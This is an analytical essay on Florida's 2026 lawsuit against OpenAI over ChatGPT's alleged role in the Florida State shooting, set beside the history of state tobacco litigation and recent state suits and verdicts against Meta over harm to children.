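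Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) adds that the warning signs look much clearer in hindsight. Most people who contemplate suicide never shoot anyone, and a student who asks what would happen after a shooting on campus may simply be afraid of one. The article also notes that ChatGPT may not have had access to earlier conversations when a later one began. The hindsight argument seems right about each question taken alone, but it is less convincing if the chatbot had access to all of them together.

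Florida's outside lawyers reject the comparison between ChatGPT and a search engine. Keller Postman's *Florida Files First-in-the-Nation Lawsuit Against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) contrasts ChatGPT, which actively generates its answers, with "static content available elsewhere on the internet". But that difference hardly matters if ChatGPT only repeated a student union's opening hours.

Critics also argue that the known harms are too few and too varied to compare with those of smoking. Dan Drazen, a personal injury lawyer in Florida, told Mak that "you're going to need a bigger sample size" before a court can call the harm foreseeable. Tone cites a tracker that counted nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, which is few compared with the millions of people who use ChatGPT in Florida alone. Lawsuits are a poor measure of harm, since most injured people never sue. Still, smoking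 kills up to half of those who never quit, and nobody has shown a death rate anywhere near that for chatbots.

Jane Bambauer, the media law professor, didn't endorse Florida's suit, but one of her remarks helps it. While explaining the premise of Section 230, she said that a person harmed by a chatbot has no other party to sue, which suggests that the law won't protect OpenAI. In the same interview she said of research on AI's effects, "we have almost nothing, and the models keep changing."

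Tone also quotes her view that courts usually treat general statements online as "buyer beware", unless the speaker gives some kind of warranty. Overall, this puts her closer to the sceptics. But her exception could help Florida, because a promise that ChatGPT keeps teenagers "safe by default" sounds rather like a warranty.

### The case for leaving it to legislatures

Someone can think chatbots need stricter rules and still dislike using lawsuits to get them. Michelle Lopes Maldonado works on AI policy at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank whose funders include Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. She told Mak that the litigation reflects frustration at the lack of a uniform federal standard. She wants Congress to write one that protects people "against the harms that should be reasonably foreseeable", and she wants the government to revise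 the rules as the technology changes.

Her funders would probably prefer one national rule to 50 state ones, but that doesn't make her wrong. A jury in Highlands County will hear evidence from two opposing sides about one company's past conduct, while a legislature can consult anyone, cover every chatbot and amend its rules when they fail. Nine states are now suing, so judges could also reach different conclusions about the same product. The Trump administration made a similar point in March 2026 when, as Rinkerman notes, it called for a federal framework to prevent "a fragmented patchwork of state regulations".

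The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, objects that software disputes used to fall almost entirely under contract law and that product liability is much less predictable. Contract law may well be enough for a business customer whose software fails, but it offers very little to the families of the people shot at Florida State, because the victims had no contract with OpenAI over the gunman's conversations.

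Congress may not act. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2026) argues that AI companies have spent fortunes on avoiding regulation, and that control "will come from legal liability, if it is to come at all". This is too pessimistic about the states. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* lists new chatbot laws in California, Washington and Oregon, which mainly require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to add safeguards against answers that could encourage suicide. However, people who complain of a regulatory patchwork want to avoid separate state laws.

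In December 2025 DeSantis proposed an AI bill of rights that would have let parents read their children's conversations with a chatbot and barred companies from offering licensed therapy through AI. Rinkerman wrote in June that the state had not put it into effect. A critic could fairly complain that Uthmeier is asking a judge for protections that Florida's legislators hadn't adopted. Uthmeier could reply that they did pass the consumer protection law he is enforcing, and wrote it broadly to cover new products.

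Lawsuits might also make legislation more likely. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, thinks they could lead to requirements that companies test their models for specific harms before releasing them, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). He concedes that these tests would be narrower than the safety testing some people want, but he hopes the cases will break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated".

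### Is the suit political?

OpenAI has hinted that Uthmeier singled it out. After Florida requested the injunction, the company's spokesman told Walker and Lotz that it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Uthmeier responded by challenging Altman to join the request "if Sam Altman meant what he said about slowing down". That doesn't explain why Florida sued only OpenAI. A better answer would be that the accused Florida State gunman used ChatGPT.

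There are some grounds for suspicion. Uthmeier is a Republican politician whose office was on the ballot in November 2026, and he publicly blamed OpenAI for the shooting before his investigation had produced any answers. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he sued when OpenAI was weeks away from filing for a stock market listing. That timing guaranteed attention and perhaps added pressure to settle.

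But the suit doesn't follow party lines very well. Uthmeier is acting against the wishes of a Republican White House that wants fewer state rules on AI, and Arizona's attorney general, who sued in October, is a Democrat. Attorneys general often hope for higher office, but an ambitious one can still have a sound case, and a judge will mostly care about whether Florida can prove its claims.

### Where the three camps disagree

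Supporters of the comparison, its critics and those who would rather leave the matter to legislatures disagree mainly on these points:

- What did OpenAI know? Uthmeier says it ignored warnings, and the company denies wrongdoing. Its internal messages are the most likely evidence to settle this.
- Did ChatGPT supply facts or encouragement? The answer probably differs from case to case, and it depends on complete chat logs rather than the excerpts that lawyers choose to quote.
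- How much harm do chatbots cause? Goldberg would rely on the record of a single conversation, while Drazen and Bambauer want evidence from many more people.
- Is an answer a product, protected speech or both? If judges treat every answer as speech, Florida could lose most of its claims about design and keep the ones about advertising.
- Can OpenAI block dangerous answers without losing many useful ones? Tone expects developers to use blunt tools, and Florida maintains that a safer design is possible. Engineers could test this.
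- Will Congress pass a real safety standard? If it does, Maldonado's case against lawsuits becomes much stronger. If it only stops the states from acting, families will have lost one form of protection and gained nothing in return.

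## How the states defeated the tobacco companies

Between July 1997 and November 1998, the cigarette companies settled with all 50 states, four separately and the other 46 together, and no jury ever ordered a company to repay a state's medical bills. Until then the industry had been almost unbeatable in court. Smokers and their families had filed more than 800 lawsuits since 1954, but as late as August 1996 the companies had never paid "a dime in damages", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Untested Theory Becoming Tobacco Firms Top Threat* (1996).

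### Why smokers lost

The companies argued that smoking was a personal choice, and that anyone who kept buying cigarettes knew the danger and accepted the risk. From 1966, federal law required a health warning on every packet, which made this argument even easier to win.

Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942, sued three cigarette companies in New Jersey in 1983 and died of lung cancer the next year. The 1988 trial lasted four months. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), the jurors found that one of the companies, Liggett, had failed to warn her properly before 1966 and had broken promises its advertisements made about health. But they found that she had knowingly taken the risk, and they assigned her 80% of the responsibility. New Jersey law barred damages for a plaintiff who was more than half at fault, so her estate got nothing. The jury awarded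 her husband $400,000 for the broken promises, but an appeals court ordered a new trial on several issues and the family never collected.

The judge had already thrown out the claim about the cigarette's design because Rose Cipollone's husband hadn't shown that the companies' failure to sell a safer cigarette caused her cancer, according to *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* in the *Tulane Law Review*.

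Few families could afford to get this far. *Up in Smoke* (Wietlispach, 2025) quotes an industry insider who boasted that the companies made such cases "extremely burdensome and expensive for plaintiffs' lawyers" and won by making the other side spend all its money.

In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal labelling law preempted claims that cigarette advertising after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings. The label also protected the companies by helping them argue that smokers knew the risk. But the Court let smokers sue over promises that a company had chosen to make, and over deliberate fraud. That left a way to win for anyone who could prove fraud, but the Cipollone jury had rejected the fraud claims, and most of the evidence was still in the companies' files.

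### Mississippi sues for its own losses

Mike Moore, the attorney general of Mississippi, worked with a group of lawyers to find a way around the personal choice defence. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, was paying to treat sick smokers, and Moore put Mississippi's bill at about $100 million a year. As he told the Los Angeles Times, "The state of Mississippi didn't smoke cigarettes", so it had lost money without choosing to take a risk.

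Moore sued on 23 May 1994. Under a rule called subrogation, an insurer that pays for someone's injury can usually sue whoever caused it, but it has only the rights the patient had. If the patient accepted the risk, the insurer loses too. Moore therefore sued for the state's own loss. The magazine Governing describes his theory as unjust enrichment, in which the companies kept the profits from cigarettes while the state paid for the illnesses.

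According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Moore filed in chancery court, where a judge would decide the case, because juries had been unwilling to rule against the companies. The state's governor, Kirk Fordice, tried to stop the suit, arguing that Moore needed his approval. The Los Angeles Times' *Mississippi High Court Allows Suit Against Tobacco Firms* reports that the state's highest court ruled against both Fordice and the companies, clearing the way for a June 1997 trial.

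The theory was open to serious objections. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the example of an injured skier. If he can't win a suit against the ski maker, neither can the private insurer that paid his hospital bill, and it is hard to see why a public insurer should be able to. The economist Kip Viscusi argued that smokers saved governments money, because they paid cigarette taxes and often died before they could collect much of their pensions. The states replied that a company shouldn't get credit for killing its customers early. That is a good moral argument, but it doesn't show that smoking cost governments money overall.

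Some judges agreed with the critics. In 1998, Iowa's highest court refused to let the state recover its Medicaid costs under similar theories. Moore's idea gave the states a way to sue, but they were far from certain to win.

### Florida changes the law

Florida dealt with the subrogation problem by passing a statute. On 26 May 1994, three days after Mississippi sued, Governor Lawton Chiles signed legislation that allowed the state to sue on behalf of all Medicaid patients who smoked, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *More States Plan to Sue For Costs Of Smoking*. The legislation amended the Medicaid Third-Party Liability Act and gave the state its own claim, which didn't depend on what any patient could have won.

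The amended act also told courts to ignore the defences that had defeated smokers' lawsuits, including the smoker's own carelessness and acceptance of the risk. And it let the state prove causation and costs with statistics. For example, if a quarter of Medicaid patients smoke and smokers get lung cancer 20 times as often as non-smokers, there will be 500 cases among smokers for every 75 among non-smokers. If nobody smoked, there would be 100 cases instead of 575, so smoking accounts for 475 cases, or 83%. A state that had spent $10 million treating lung cancer could claim $8.3 million, even though nobody could say which patients would have stayed healthy.

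The method works well only when a product greatly raises the risk of harm. If smokers got an illness just 1.2 times as often as other people, the same calculation would attribute less than 5% of the cases to smoking, and a modest error in the research could invalidate the claim.

Business groups and Philip Morris challenged the law before Florida had even sued. In Supreme Court of Florida's *Agency for Health Care v. Assoc. Indus* (1996), the justices upheld most of it by four votes to three:

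| What the 1994 law provided | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| Companies can't use defences based on the smoker's conduct | Valid on its face, but companies may challenge how a court applies it |
| The state can claim for all its patients in one case | Valid |
| The state can prove causation and costs with statistics | Valid, within the normal rules of evidence |
| The state need not identify the patients | Invalid, because a company couldn't check whether a patient had used its product |
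| Each company can be liable by market share and also for the whole sum | The state may use either rule, but not both together |
| A fixed deadline for suing over a product no longer applies | Valid, except for claims that had already expired |

The state still had to prove that the companies had been negligent or had sold a defective product, that smoking had caused the illnesses, and that Florida had paid to treat them. It could use the new claim to recover only payments made after 1 July 1994.

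The dissenting justices thought the law was arbitrary. Justice Grimes imagined a man with diabetes who takes a cold remedy despite a warning on the packet. If he pays his own medical bill and sues, the manufacturer can argue that he ignored the warning. If Medicaid pays and the state sues, the manufacturer can't make that argument, although the man and the medicine are the same. Grimes also pointed out that Florida could have raised the tax on cigarettes instead.

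This is a strong objection, and one member of the majority partly shared it. Justice Wells, whose vote the state needed, found it hard to justify using the law against products without tobacco's "peculiar and substantial Medicaid cost potential". Chiles had ordered officials to use the law only against the tobacco industry, but its text covered anyone whose wrongdoing had cost Medicaid money.

The law was unpopular with business, and legislators soon voted to repeal it. Chiles vetoed the repeal in 1995, but legislators succeeded after the tobacco case had settled. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Research & Economic Impact Statement* (1998) records that the repeal applied retroactively to July 1994 but exempted suits filed before March 1998. Florida had won its tobacco settlement with the 1994 provisions. The state now leads the litigation against chatbots, but Uthmeier can't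 use those provisions against OpenAI because of the repeal.

### The companies' own papers

Seven tobacco executives told Congress under oath in April 1994 that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers printed evidence that the industry had known for decades that it was. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's documents. An anonymous sender mailed a set to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco. In one 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer had written, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug."

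The papers damaged the personal choice defence, because a smoker can't properly accept a risk that the seller is hiding. They also put far more money at stake. The Christian Science Monitor's *Big Tobacco Takes Another Big Hit* reports that Florida wanted $12.3 billion from the industry, with $1.3 billion for medical costs and $11 billion to punish the companies for promoting a product they allegedly knew to be dangerous. A state can't win punitive damages that large without evidence of what a company knew, so OpenAI's internal record matters for the same reason.

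Liggett, the smallest of the big cigarette makers and the least able to survive a large verdict, then settled separately from the others. In March 1996, as Fridy relates in the *Indiana Law Journal*, it agreed to pay Florida and four other states a total of $5 million in cash and a portion of its future profits, and promised to stop advertising to children. The sum was small, but until that year no tobacco company was known to have paid anything to settle a health claim. A year later Liggett settled with more states, admitted that smoking was addictive and caused cancer, and agreed to hand over documents about its dealings with the other companies.

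Minnesota pursued documents more persistently than any other state. Its attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, sued in August 1994 with a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, and his lawyers spent years fighting for the industry's files, obtaining more than 30 million pages. The companies claimed that many of the most sensitive documents were confidential legal advice, but the judge ordered the release of thousands of them after finding evidence that the companies had used lawyers to help conceal wrongdoing. The case went to trial in 1998, and the companies settled in May for more than $6 billion, just before the jury was due to start deliberating.

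Florida and Mississippi both settled in 1997, before the Minnesota trial had brought out the largest collection of company documents, so the documents' role is easy to exaggerate. But the companies could see that each new case would expose more of their files, which plaintiffs everywhere could then use.

### Florida's settlement

Florida filed its suit in Palm Beach County in February 1995. Jury selection started on 1 August 1997. Time's *Marlboro Man Falls in Florida* reports that Geoffrey Bible, the head of Philip Morris, admitted in testimony that smoking "might" be responsible for as many as 100,000 deaths. On 25 August the companies settled for about $11.3 billion over 25 years.

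RJR Nabisco's *Form 8-K* (1997), a report to investors, reproduces the agreement. The companies promised Florida $550 million within weeks and another $200 million for a two-year campaign against youth smoking. They also agreed to make annual payments with no end date, starting at $220 million in 1998 and rising to $440 million by the sixth year, with adjustments for inflation and cigarette sales. Florida's *Revenue Estimating Conference for Tobacco Settlement Payments* (2025) forecasts these payments through the 2033–34 budget year.

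Without admitting wrongdoing, the companies also agreed to remove their billboards and public transport advertisements, and to support tighter laws on vending machines and sales to minors. In return, Florida gave up its present and future claims for money over tobacco, but kept the right to seek further changes in the companies' conduct if Congress failed to act.

Two less noticed clauses were especially important. In one, the companies acknowledged that some of the terms might have been open to constitutional challenge if Florida had imposed them, and promised not to challenge them. Cigarette advertising is a form of speech, so a court might not have been able to order everything the companies accepted voluntarily. The other was a "most favored nation" clause, which entitled Florida to better terms if another state later got them. The companies therefore couldn't offer more money to a state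 that was holding out without also paying Florida more. After Minnesota settled, Florida and the companies agreed to add some of Minnesota's better terms to their own settlement.

### The fight over fees

Florida had hired private lawyers on a contingency fee, which would pay them 25% of the recovery if they won and nothing if they lost. The Supreme Court of Florida's *State v. American Tobacco Co* (1998) quotes the state's reason, that "not a single case of this nature has ever been won". Florida wanted the lawyers to risk their own money instead of the taxpayers'.

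The lawyers' 25% fee became contentious once they had won more than $11 billion. On the day the court approved the settlement, one of the lawyers filed a lien, a legal claim on the money, to secure their fees. The trial judge, Harold Cohen, calculated the fee at $233 million per lawyer and said it "shocks the conscience of the Court", according to the Cato Institute. The attorney general wanted to apply the 25% only to the part of the settlement that repaid Medicaid, while the lawyers wanted a quarter of a larger sum (Florida Senate, 1998).

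Cohen refused to enforce the contract, but an appeals court reversed his ruling because he hadn't given the lawyers a proper hearing. In April 1998 the trial court ordered a $50 million advance to the lawyers from the settlement money. The Supreme Court of Florida cancelled the advance in November and ruled that all the money then held by the court had to go to the state, though the lawyers could still sue separately under their contract.

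The tobacco companies ended up paying the state's lawyers, and the settlement left the fee to three arbitrators. ABA Journal's *Sunshine State Freezes Caps* puts the award at $3.4 billion, on top of what the state received. The Cato Institute objects that taxpayers still bore the cost, because companies that expect a large legal bill will offer the state less. That is probably true to some extent, but nobody knew how large the award would be when Florida settled, and the amount surprised even the companies.

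The controversy lasted for years. In 2010 Florida's legislature capped the contingency fees the attorney general could pay outside firms at $50 million per case. The cap could affect firms in later suits, including the one against OpenAI. Steven Yerrid, one of the private lawyers in the tobacco case, told ABA Journal at the time that he would refuse if Florida asked him to represent it again.

### From a failed national deal to the Master Settlement Agreement

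By the time Florida settled, the industry was already trying to end all the litigation at once. On 20 June 1997 Moore and other attorneys general announced an agreement to resolve 40 state suits and about 18 private class actions, according to the Multinational Monitor. The companies would pay $368 billion over 25 years and accept federal regulation and severe limits on advertising. In exchange they wanted protection from some future lawsuits, according to a press report reposted in the Media Awareness Project's *Florida tobacco lawsuit settled*.

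Only Congress could grant that protection, because the attorneys general had no power to take away other people's right to sue. In 1998, senators rewrote the deal, raising the price to more than $500 billion and removing much of the protection. The companies turned against it. That June, supporters couldn't get enough votes to end debate in the Senate, and the bill failed.

The companies and the remaining states then negotiated a smaller deal that didn't need Congress. This deal, the Master Settlement Agreement, ended most states' suits against the largest cigarette makers. Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard signed it in November 1998 with 46 states, five territories and Washington, DC. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota kept their own earlier agreements. The 46 states expected about $206 billion over the first 25 years, with payments continuing after that.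 The American Cancer Society's *The Master Settlement Agreement* gives $246 billion, which appears to include the four earlier agreements.

The marketing limits were more specific than the terms of a typical verdict. The Montana Department of Justice lists a ban on cartoon characters, a ban on targeting young people, and a 14-square-foot limit on tobacco advertisements outside shops. The companies had to remove their billboards nationwide. They also had to publish the documents from the state lawsuits on a searchable website and keep it running for ten years, according to the Vermont Attorney General's Office (2019).

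The settlement ended the state suits, which had threatened the companies with dozens of expensive trials. It didn't protect them from suits by individual smokers, whose claims the states had no power to give up, as Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement* makes clear. Some of those smokers' families have since used the documents effectively. Wietlispach describes the case of Willie Evans, whose mother became addicted to Newport cigarettes at 13 and later died of cancer. A jury awarded him $152 million, and the manufacturer, Lorillard, settled for $79 million while its appeal was pending.

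The agreement also protected the big companies from cheaper rivals. New manufacturers that hadn't signed could have undercut them because they had no settlement to pay for, so the agreement encouraged the states to pass laws making such manufacturers put comparable sums into escrow accounts to cover future claims against them. About 40 more companies eventually joined. Critics compared the arrangement to a cartel run with the states' help, and it did make it easier for the leading companies to raise their prices.

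### How the payments reduced smoking

A company that pays a fixed fine can't usually recover it by raising prices. If a higher price would have increased its profits, it would have charged that price already. The tobacco payments worked differently because they depended on sales. Each company paid in proportion to its market share, and the total rose or fell with the number of cigarettes the industry sold. Every extra packet therefore added to a company's bill, much as a tax would, and its main competitors faced the same cost.

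Florida's annual payment is 5.5% of a national sum that reaches $8 billion in the sixth year, before adjustments, which makes Florida's share $440 million. The industry sold about 471 billion cigarettes in 1997, or 23.6 billion packets of 20, so $8 billion comes to 34 cents a packet. When the 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, the leading companies immediately raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a packet, so they passed on the whole cost of the settlement, and apparently more.

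Economists commonly estimate that a 10% rise in cigarette prices reduces consumption by about 4%. A packet cost a little over $2 in 1998, so an extra 45 cents raised the price by roughly 20% and should have cut sales by about 8%. Sales fell 10% in 1999, according to the Florida Office of Economic and Demographic Research's *Tobacco Settlement Payments to Florida*, after falling less than 5% the year before. The settlement doesn't account for the whole drop, because smoking was already in decline and the companies raised prices again during 1999. But the timing and size of the drop fit the theory well.

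The states had accused the companies of deceiving smokers, and then smokers paid most of the bill. Many of them were poor, and the ones who couldn't quit got little in return. But people who smoked less or never started because of the price avoided a serious risk to their lives.

Rabin (2015), in *Tobacco Control Strategies*, considers litigation and advertising controls somewhat less successful at reducing smoking than public information, clean air rules and taxes. His ranking seems right for the lawsuits themselves, but litigation is harder to separate from taxes than it suggests, because much of the settlements' effect on smoking came from making cigarettes more expensive.

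### Where the money went

Moore still judges the campaign by its effect on children. He told The Meridian Star in *Tobacco lawsuit settled 25 years ago* that youth smoking in Mississippi had fallen from 27% to less than 4%. Taxes, smoking bans and e-cigarettes probably also contributed to the decline. The same article reports that Mississippi broke its promise to keep the settlement money in a trust fund.

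Most states had made no binding promise about how they would spend the settlement money. The American Cancer Society points out that the Master Settlement Agreement didn't include any spending requirements. When North Dakota legislators asked their attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, whether the money could pay for a dike in Grand Forks, she answered that they could use it "for whatever you want", according to the legislature's records, though she advised them to spend part of it on public health. The Government Accountability Office, which audits public spending for Congress, found that between 2000 and 2005 the 46 states devoted only about 3.5% of their payments to tobacco control and more than a fifth to covering budget shortfalls.

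Florida began better because its settlement reserved $200 million for a campaign against youth smoking. Teenage smoking dropped sharply in the first two years, but legislators soon cut the campaign's budget. Orlando Weekly's *Up in Smoke* contrasts the settlement with the 1999 state budget, which gave businesses and homeowners a billion-dollar tax break and left 850,000 children without health insurance. In 2006 Florida's voters amended the state constitution to guarantee money for prevention, which many people assumed the settlement had already done.

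The legal basis of the suits was recovering money the states had already spent, not prevention. Once a state has its money back, its legislature can reasonably claim the right to decide how to use it. The payments also gave states a financial interest in cigarettes, since states receive less when people smoke less. The Heritage Foundation's *Federal Litigation Against the Tobacco Industry* calls the money a "windfall", and it was one for many state budgets.

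### The conditions for success

Similar products can lead to very different lawsuits. Engstrom and Rabin (2021), in *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation*, make this point about tobacco and prescription opioids, which are both addictive and deadly but differ in many less obvious ways. Against the cigarette companies, the states had these advantages:

- **A loss of their own.** Medicaid bills gave each state a large claim that didn't depend on excusing the smoker's choice, and Florida passed a law to protect its claim.
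- **Strong science about a uniform product.** Smoking multiplied the risk of some diseases so greatly that statistics could show the cost across a whole population.
- **Incriminating documents.** They contradicted what the companies had told the public and made huge punitive damages a realistic threat.
- **Numbers and money.** Dozens of states sued, and private lawyers paid for much of the work in the hope of a share.
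- **Defendants who could afford to settle.** A few companies controlled the market, and their addicted customers kept buying when prices rose.
- **Something to trade.** The states could end the most dangerous lawsuits, and the companies were willing to pay and accept limits on their marketing in return.

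## What happened when states used the strategy against social media

States first tried the tobacco strategy on software in their cases against social media companies, and so far they have done well. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay nearly every state up to $17.1 billion in total and to limit how long teenagers can spend on Instagram and Facebook. The Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) ranks the deal behind only the tobacco settlements among state consumer protection settlements. That ranking leaves out opioid settlements, such as the 2021 agreement by three drug distributors to pay up to $21 billion. Juries have decided only two of the social media cases about harm to children, and by early December there was no sign that an appeals court had reviewed either verdict.

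### How the suits began

As with tobacco, leaked documents helped the states early on. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's own research had found Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls, by making them feel worse about their bodies. The states could then argue that the company had studied a danger and kept quiet about it. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) lists Florida among the eight states leading the investigation that followed.

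States sued Meta in October 2023. Claims Journal's *US Supreme Court Denies Meta’s Challenge to Vermont Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general took part in the coordinated effort, some in federal court and others in their own state courts. They relied mainly on consumer protection law, and the federal suit added claims that Meta had collected data from children under 13 without parental consent.

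Mississippi had sued the tobacco companies over its own Medicaid losses, but a state that sues for deception can ask for a penalty for each violation without proving any loss. That avoids a lot of difficult statistics, but the total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, and there is no obvious way to count them.

School districts came closer to the Medicaid theory, because they argued that social media had disrupted their own work. Families sued over their children's depression, eating disorders and suicides. Federal courts sent these cases to one judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California, to handle the issues they share. She had more than 2,200 active cases by February 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *Can Social Media or AI Be a Defective Product?* (2026). By comparison, smokers filed 800 cases over four decades.

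California's state courts gathered a second group of cases in Los Angeles. Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Ready for More Big Tech Lawsuits About Design, Not Content* (2026) reports that this group has about 1,600 plaintiffs, from 350 families and 250 school districts. No court could hold that many trials, so judges in both places planned bellwether trials, which are early trials of single cases that help the two sides estimate what the remaining cases may be worth.

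### Florida's separate suit

Florida filed separately in a federal court in Florida on the same day as the main coalition. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General Moody Takes Legal Action Against Meta to Protect Children* lists two legal grounds, FDUTPA and COPPA, the children's privacy law. The case went to Gonzalez Rogers with the others, and Ashley Moody, then the attorney general, tried to have it returned to Florida for trial.

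Moody mostly failed to move the Meta case to Florida. COPPA suits generally have to begin where the defendant is located, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* (2024). Moody pointed out that Meta Payments, a subsidiary, was a Florida corporation. On 12 November 2024 Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument and told Florida to refile the COPPA claim somewhere suitable, such as northern California. But she accepted that the Florida court could hear the FDUTPA claim.

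Florida therefore kept its choice of court for the state claim but not for the federal one. That experience may explain why Uthmeier's lawyers left federal claims out of the OpenAI complaint.

Florida also sued Meta in state court in 2024. In October 2025 Alicia Polk, a judge in Pasco County, refused to dismiss the suit, and Meta asked a state appeals court to step in, according to WUSF (2025). Polk rejected both of Meta's main defences, Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026). By early December there was no public sign of how the appeals court had ruled. The judge in the OpenAI case doesn't have to follow Polk's decision, but would normally have to follow a published appeals ruling unless another Florida appeals court had disagreed with it.

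### Suing over features instead of posts

Because Section 230 shields platforms from claims over their users' posts, the plaintiffs' lawyers concentrated on features the companies had built themselves, such as endless scroll, which keeps loading new posts so the feed never ends, and autoplay, which starts the next video without the viewer choosing it. The lawyers argued that if a ten-year-old is still awake at three in the morning because the platform has no stopping point, the company caused that, whatever she was watching.

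The states compared the platforms to cigarettes and casinos. The casino is the better comparison because slot machines, like the platforms, give people no natural stopping point. Cigarettes are a weaker comparison because they harm people through toxic chemicals, which Instagram doesn't contain.

Meta argues that its features can't be separated from the content they display. This argument has some merit. Nobody would get addicted to an endless feed of blank pages, and choosing what to show next is much of what any publisher does. But a product can be dangerous even if it needs something else to cause harm, just as bad brakes are dangerous even though they don't hurt anyone until somebody drives the car.

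Several courts have accepted the plaintiffs' distinction, at least at an early stage. The most senior of them, Massachusetts's highest court, ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 doesn't block the state's claims about Instagram's design (Insurance Journal, 2026). The ruling allowed the case to continue, but Massachusetts still had to prove that the features hurt children.

### The Los Angeles verdict

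A 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, or Kaley, brought the first personal injury case to reach a jury. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, over an addiction she said began in childhood. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Her lawyers argued that Meta and YouTube had carelessly designed their platforms and failed to warn her of the risks.

Kaley testified that she started using social media at about six, gave up hobbies and friendships for it, and that it "caused me to compare myself to other people." That last statement fits poorly with the design theory, because she was comparing herself with people in posts. The companies' lawyers objected throughout the five-week trial that her side was straying into content, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, denied in his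 testimony that Instagram targets children.

The jurors had to decide whether each company was negligent and whether its negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming Kaley. They didn't have to find that social media was the only cause of her depression, or even the main one. This helped her because Meta argued that nobody can link a teenager's mental health to a single app. The jury still took more than 40 hours over nine days to decide, according to Huamani and Ortutay in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*.

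On 25 March 2026 the jury found both companies liable and awarded $6 million, half in compensation and half in punitive damages. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) gives Meta's share of the compensation as 70%. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. In total, Meta owed $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. California allows punitive damages only when the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, so the jurors had concluded that the companies' conduct was worse than careless.

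Both companies asked the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but she refused on 9 June. *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, quotes her finding of "substantial evidence that plaintiff was harmed by the design features of Instagram", regardless of what content the plaintiff saw there. Kuhl added that she had repeatedly told the jurors not to hold the companies liable for anything Section 230 protects.

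Meta based its First Amendment argument on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about platforms' editorial choices. Kuhl answered that the Supreme Court hadn't considered harm from the platforms' design.

Her ruling is useful to plaintiffs, but it doesn't settle whether the distinction works in practice. A judge who reviews a verdict decides only whether the evidence could support it. Nobody knows whether the jurors disregarded the posts, and testimony like Kaley's would have made that hard.

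### The New Mexico verdict

The day before, a New Mexico jury had reached a much larger verdict against Meta alone. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued in December 2023, after investigators posing as children on Facebook and Instagram received sexual material and approaches from adults. The state argued that Meta had misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children.

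Torrez used New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, which resembles Florida's FDUTPA. The New Mexico act bars companies from knowingly making misleading statements to customers and from taking grossly unfair advantage of them. Civil penalties apply only to wilful violations. As under FDUTPA, the state didn't need to identify a specific child who had been harmed. The jury found that Meta had hidden the full scope of its apps' effects on mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*.

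The penalty was $375 million. The act allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the total implies at least 75,000 violations. Because the penalty was a punishment rather than an estimate of what the children had suffered, comparing it with Kaley's $6 million doesn't show which case involved more harm.

In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the public nuisance part of the case. WPLG's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that he compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution. The comparison is a clever answer to the objection that depression and anxiety are private injuries, because factory smoke also makes people ill one at a time. Its weakness is that people can't choose whether to breathe the air in their town, while they can at least try to stay off Instagram.

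Biedscheid ordered Meta to protect its youngest users and to pay another $567 million, which Torrez said would go towards youth mental health and education about social media. The two awards totaled $942 million. KRWG's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) notes that investors seemed unconcerned. Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion explains why, since the company earned the equivalent of both awards in about six days.

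The state's second victory was far bigger and had nothing to do with addiction. Another jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about topics including data privacy and hate speech, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The jury counted 43,899,720 violations. At $5,000 each, the penalties came to $219 billion, which the judge cut to $25 billion on 21 October. Hendricks (2026) reports in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the amount owed grows by 15% a year until Meta pays.

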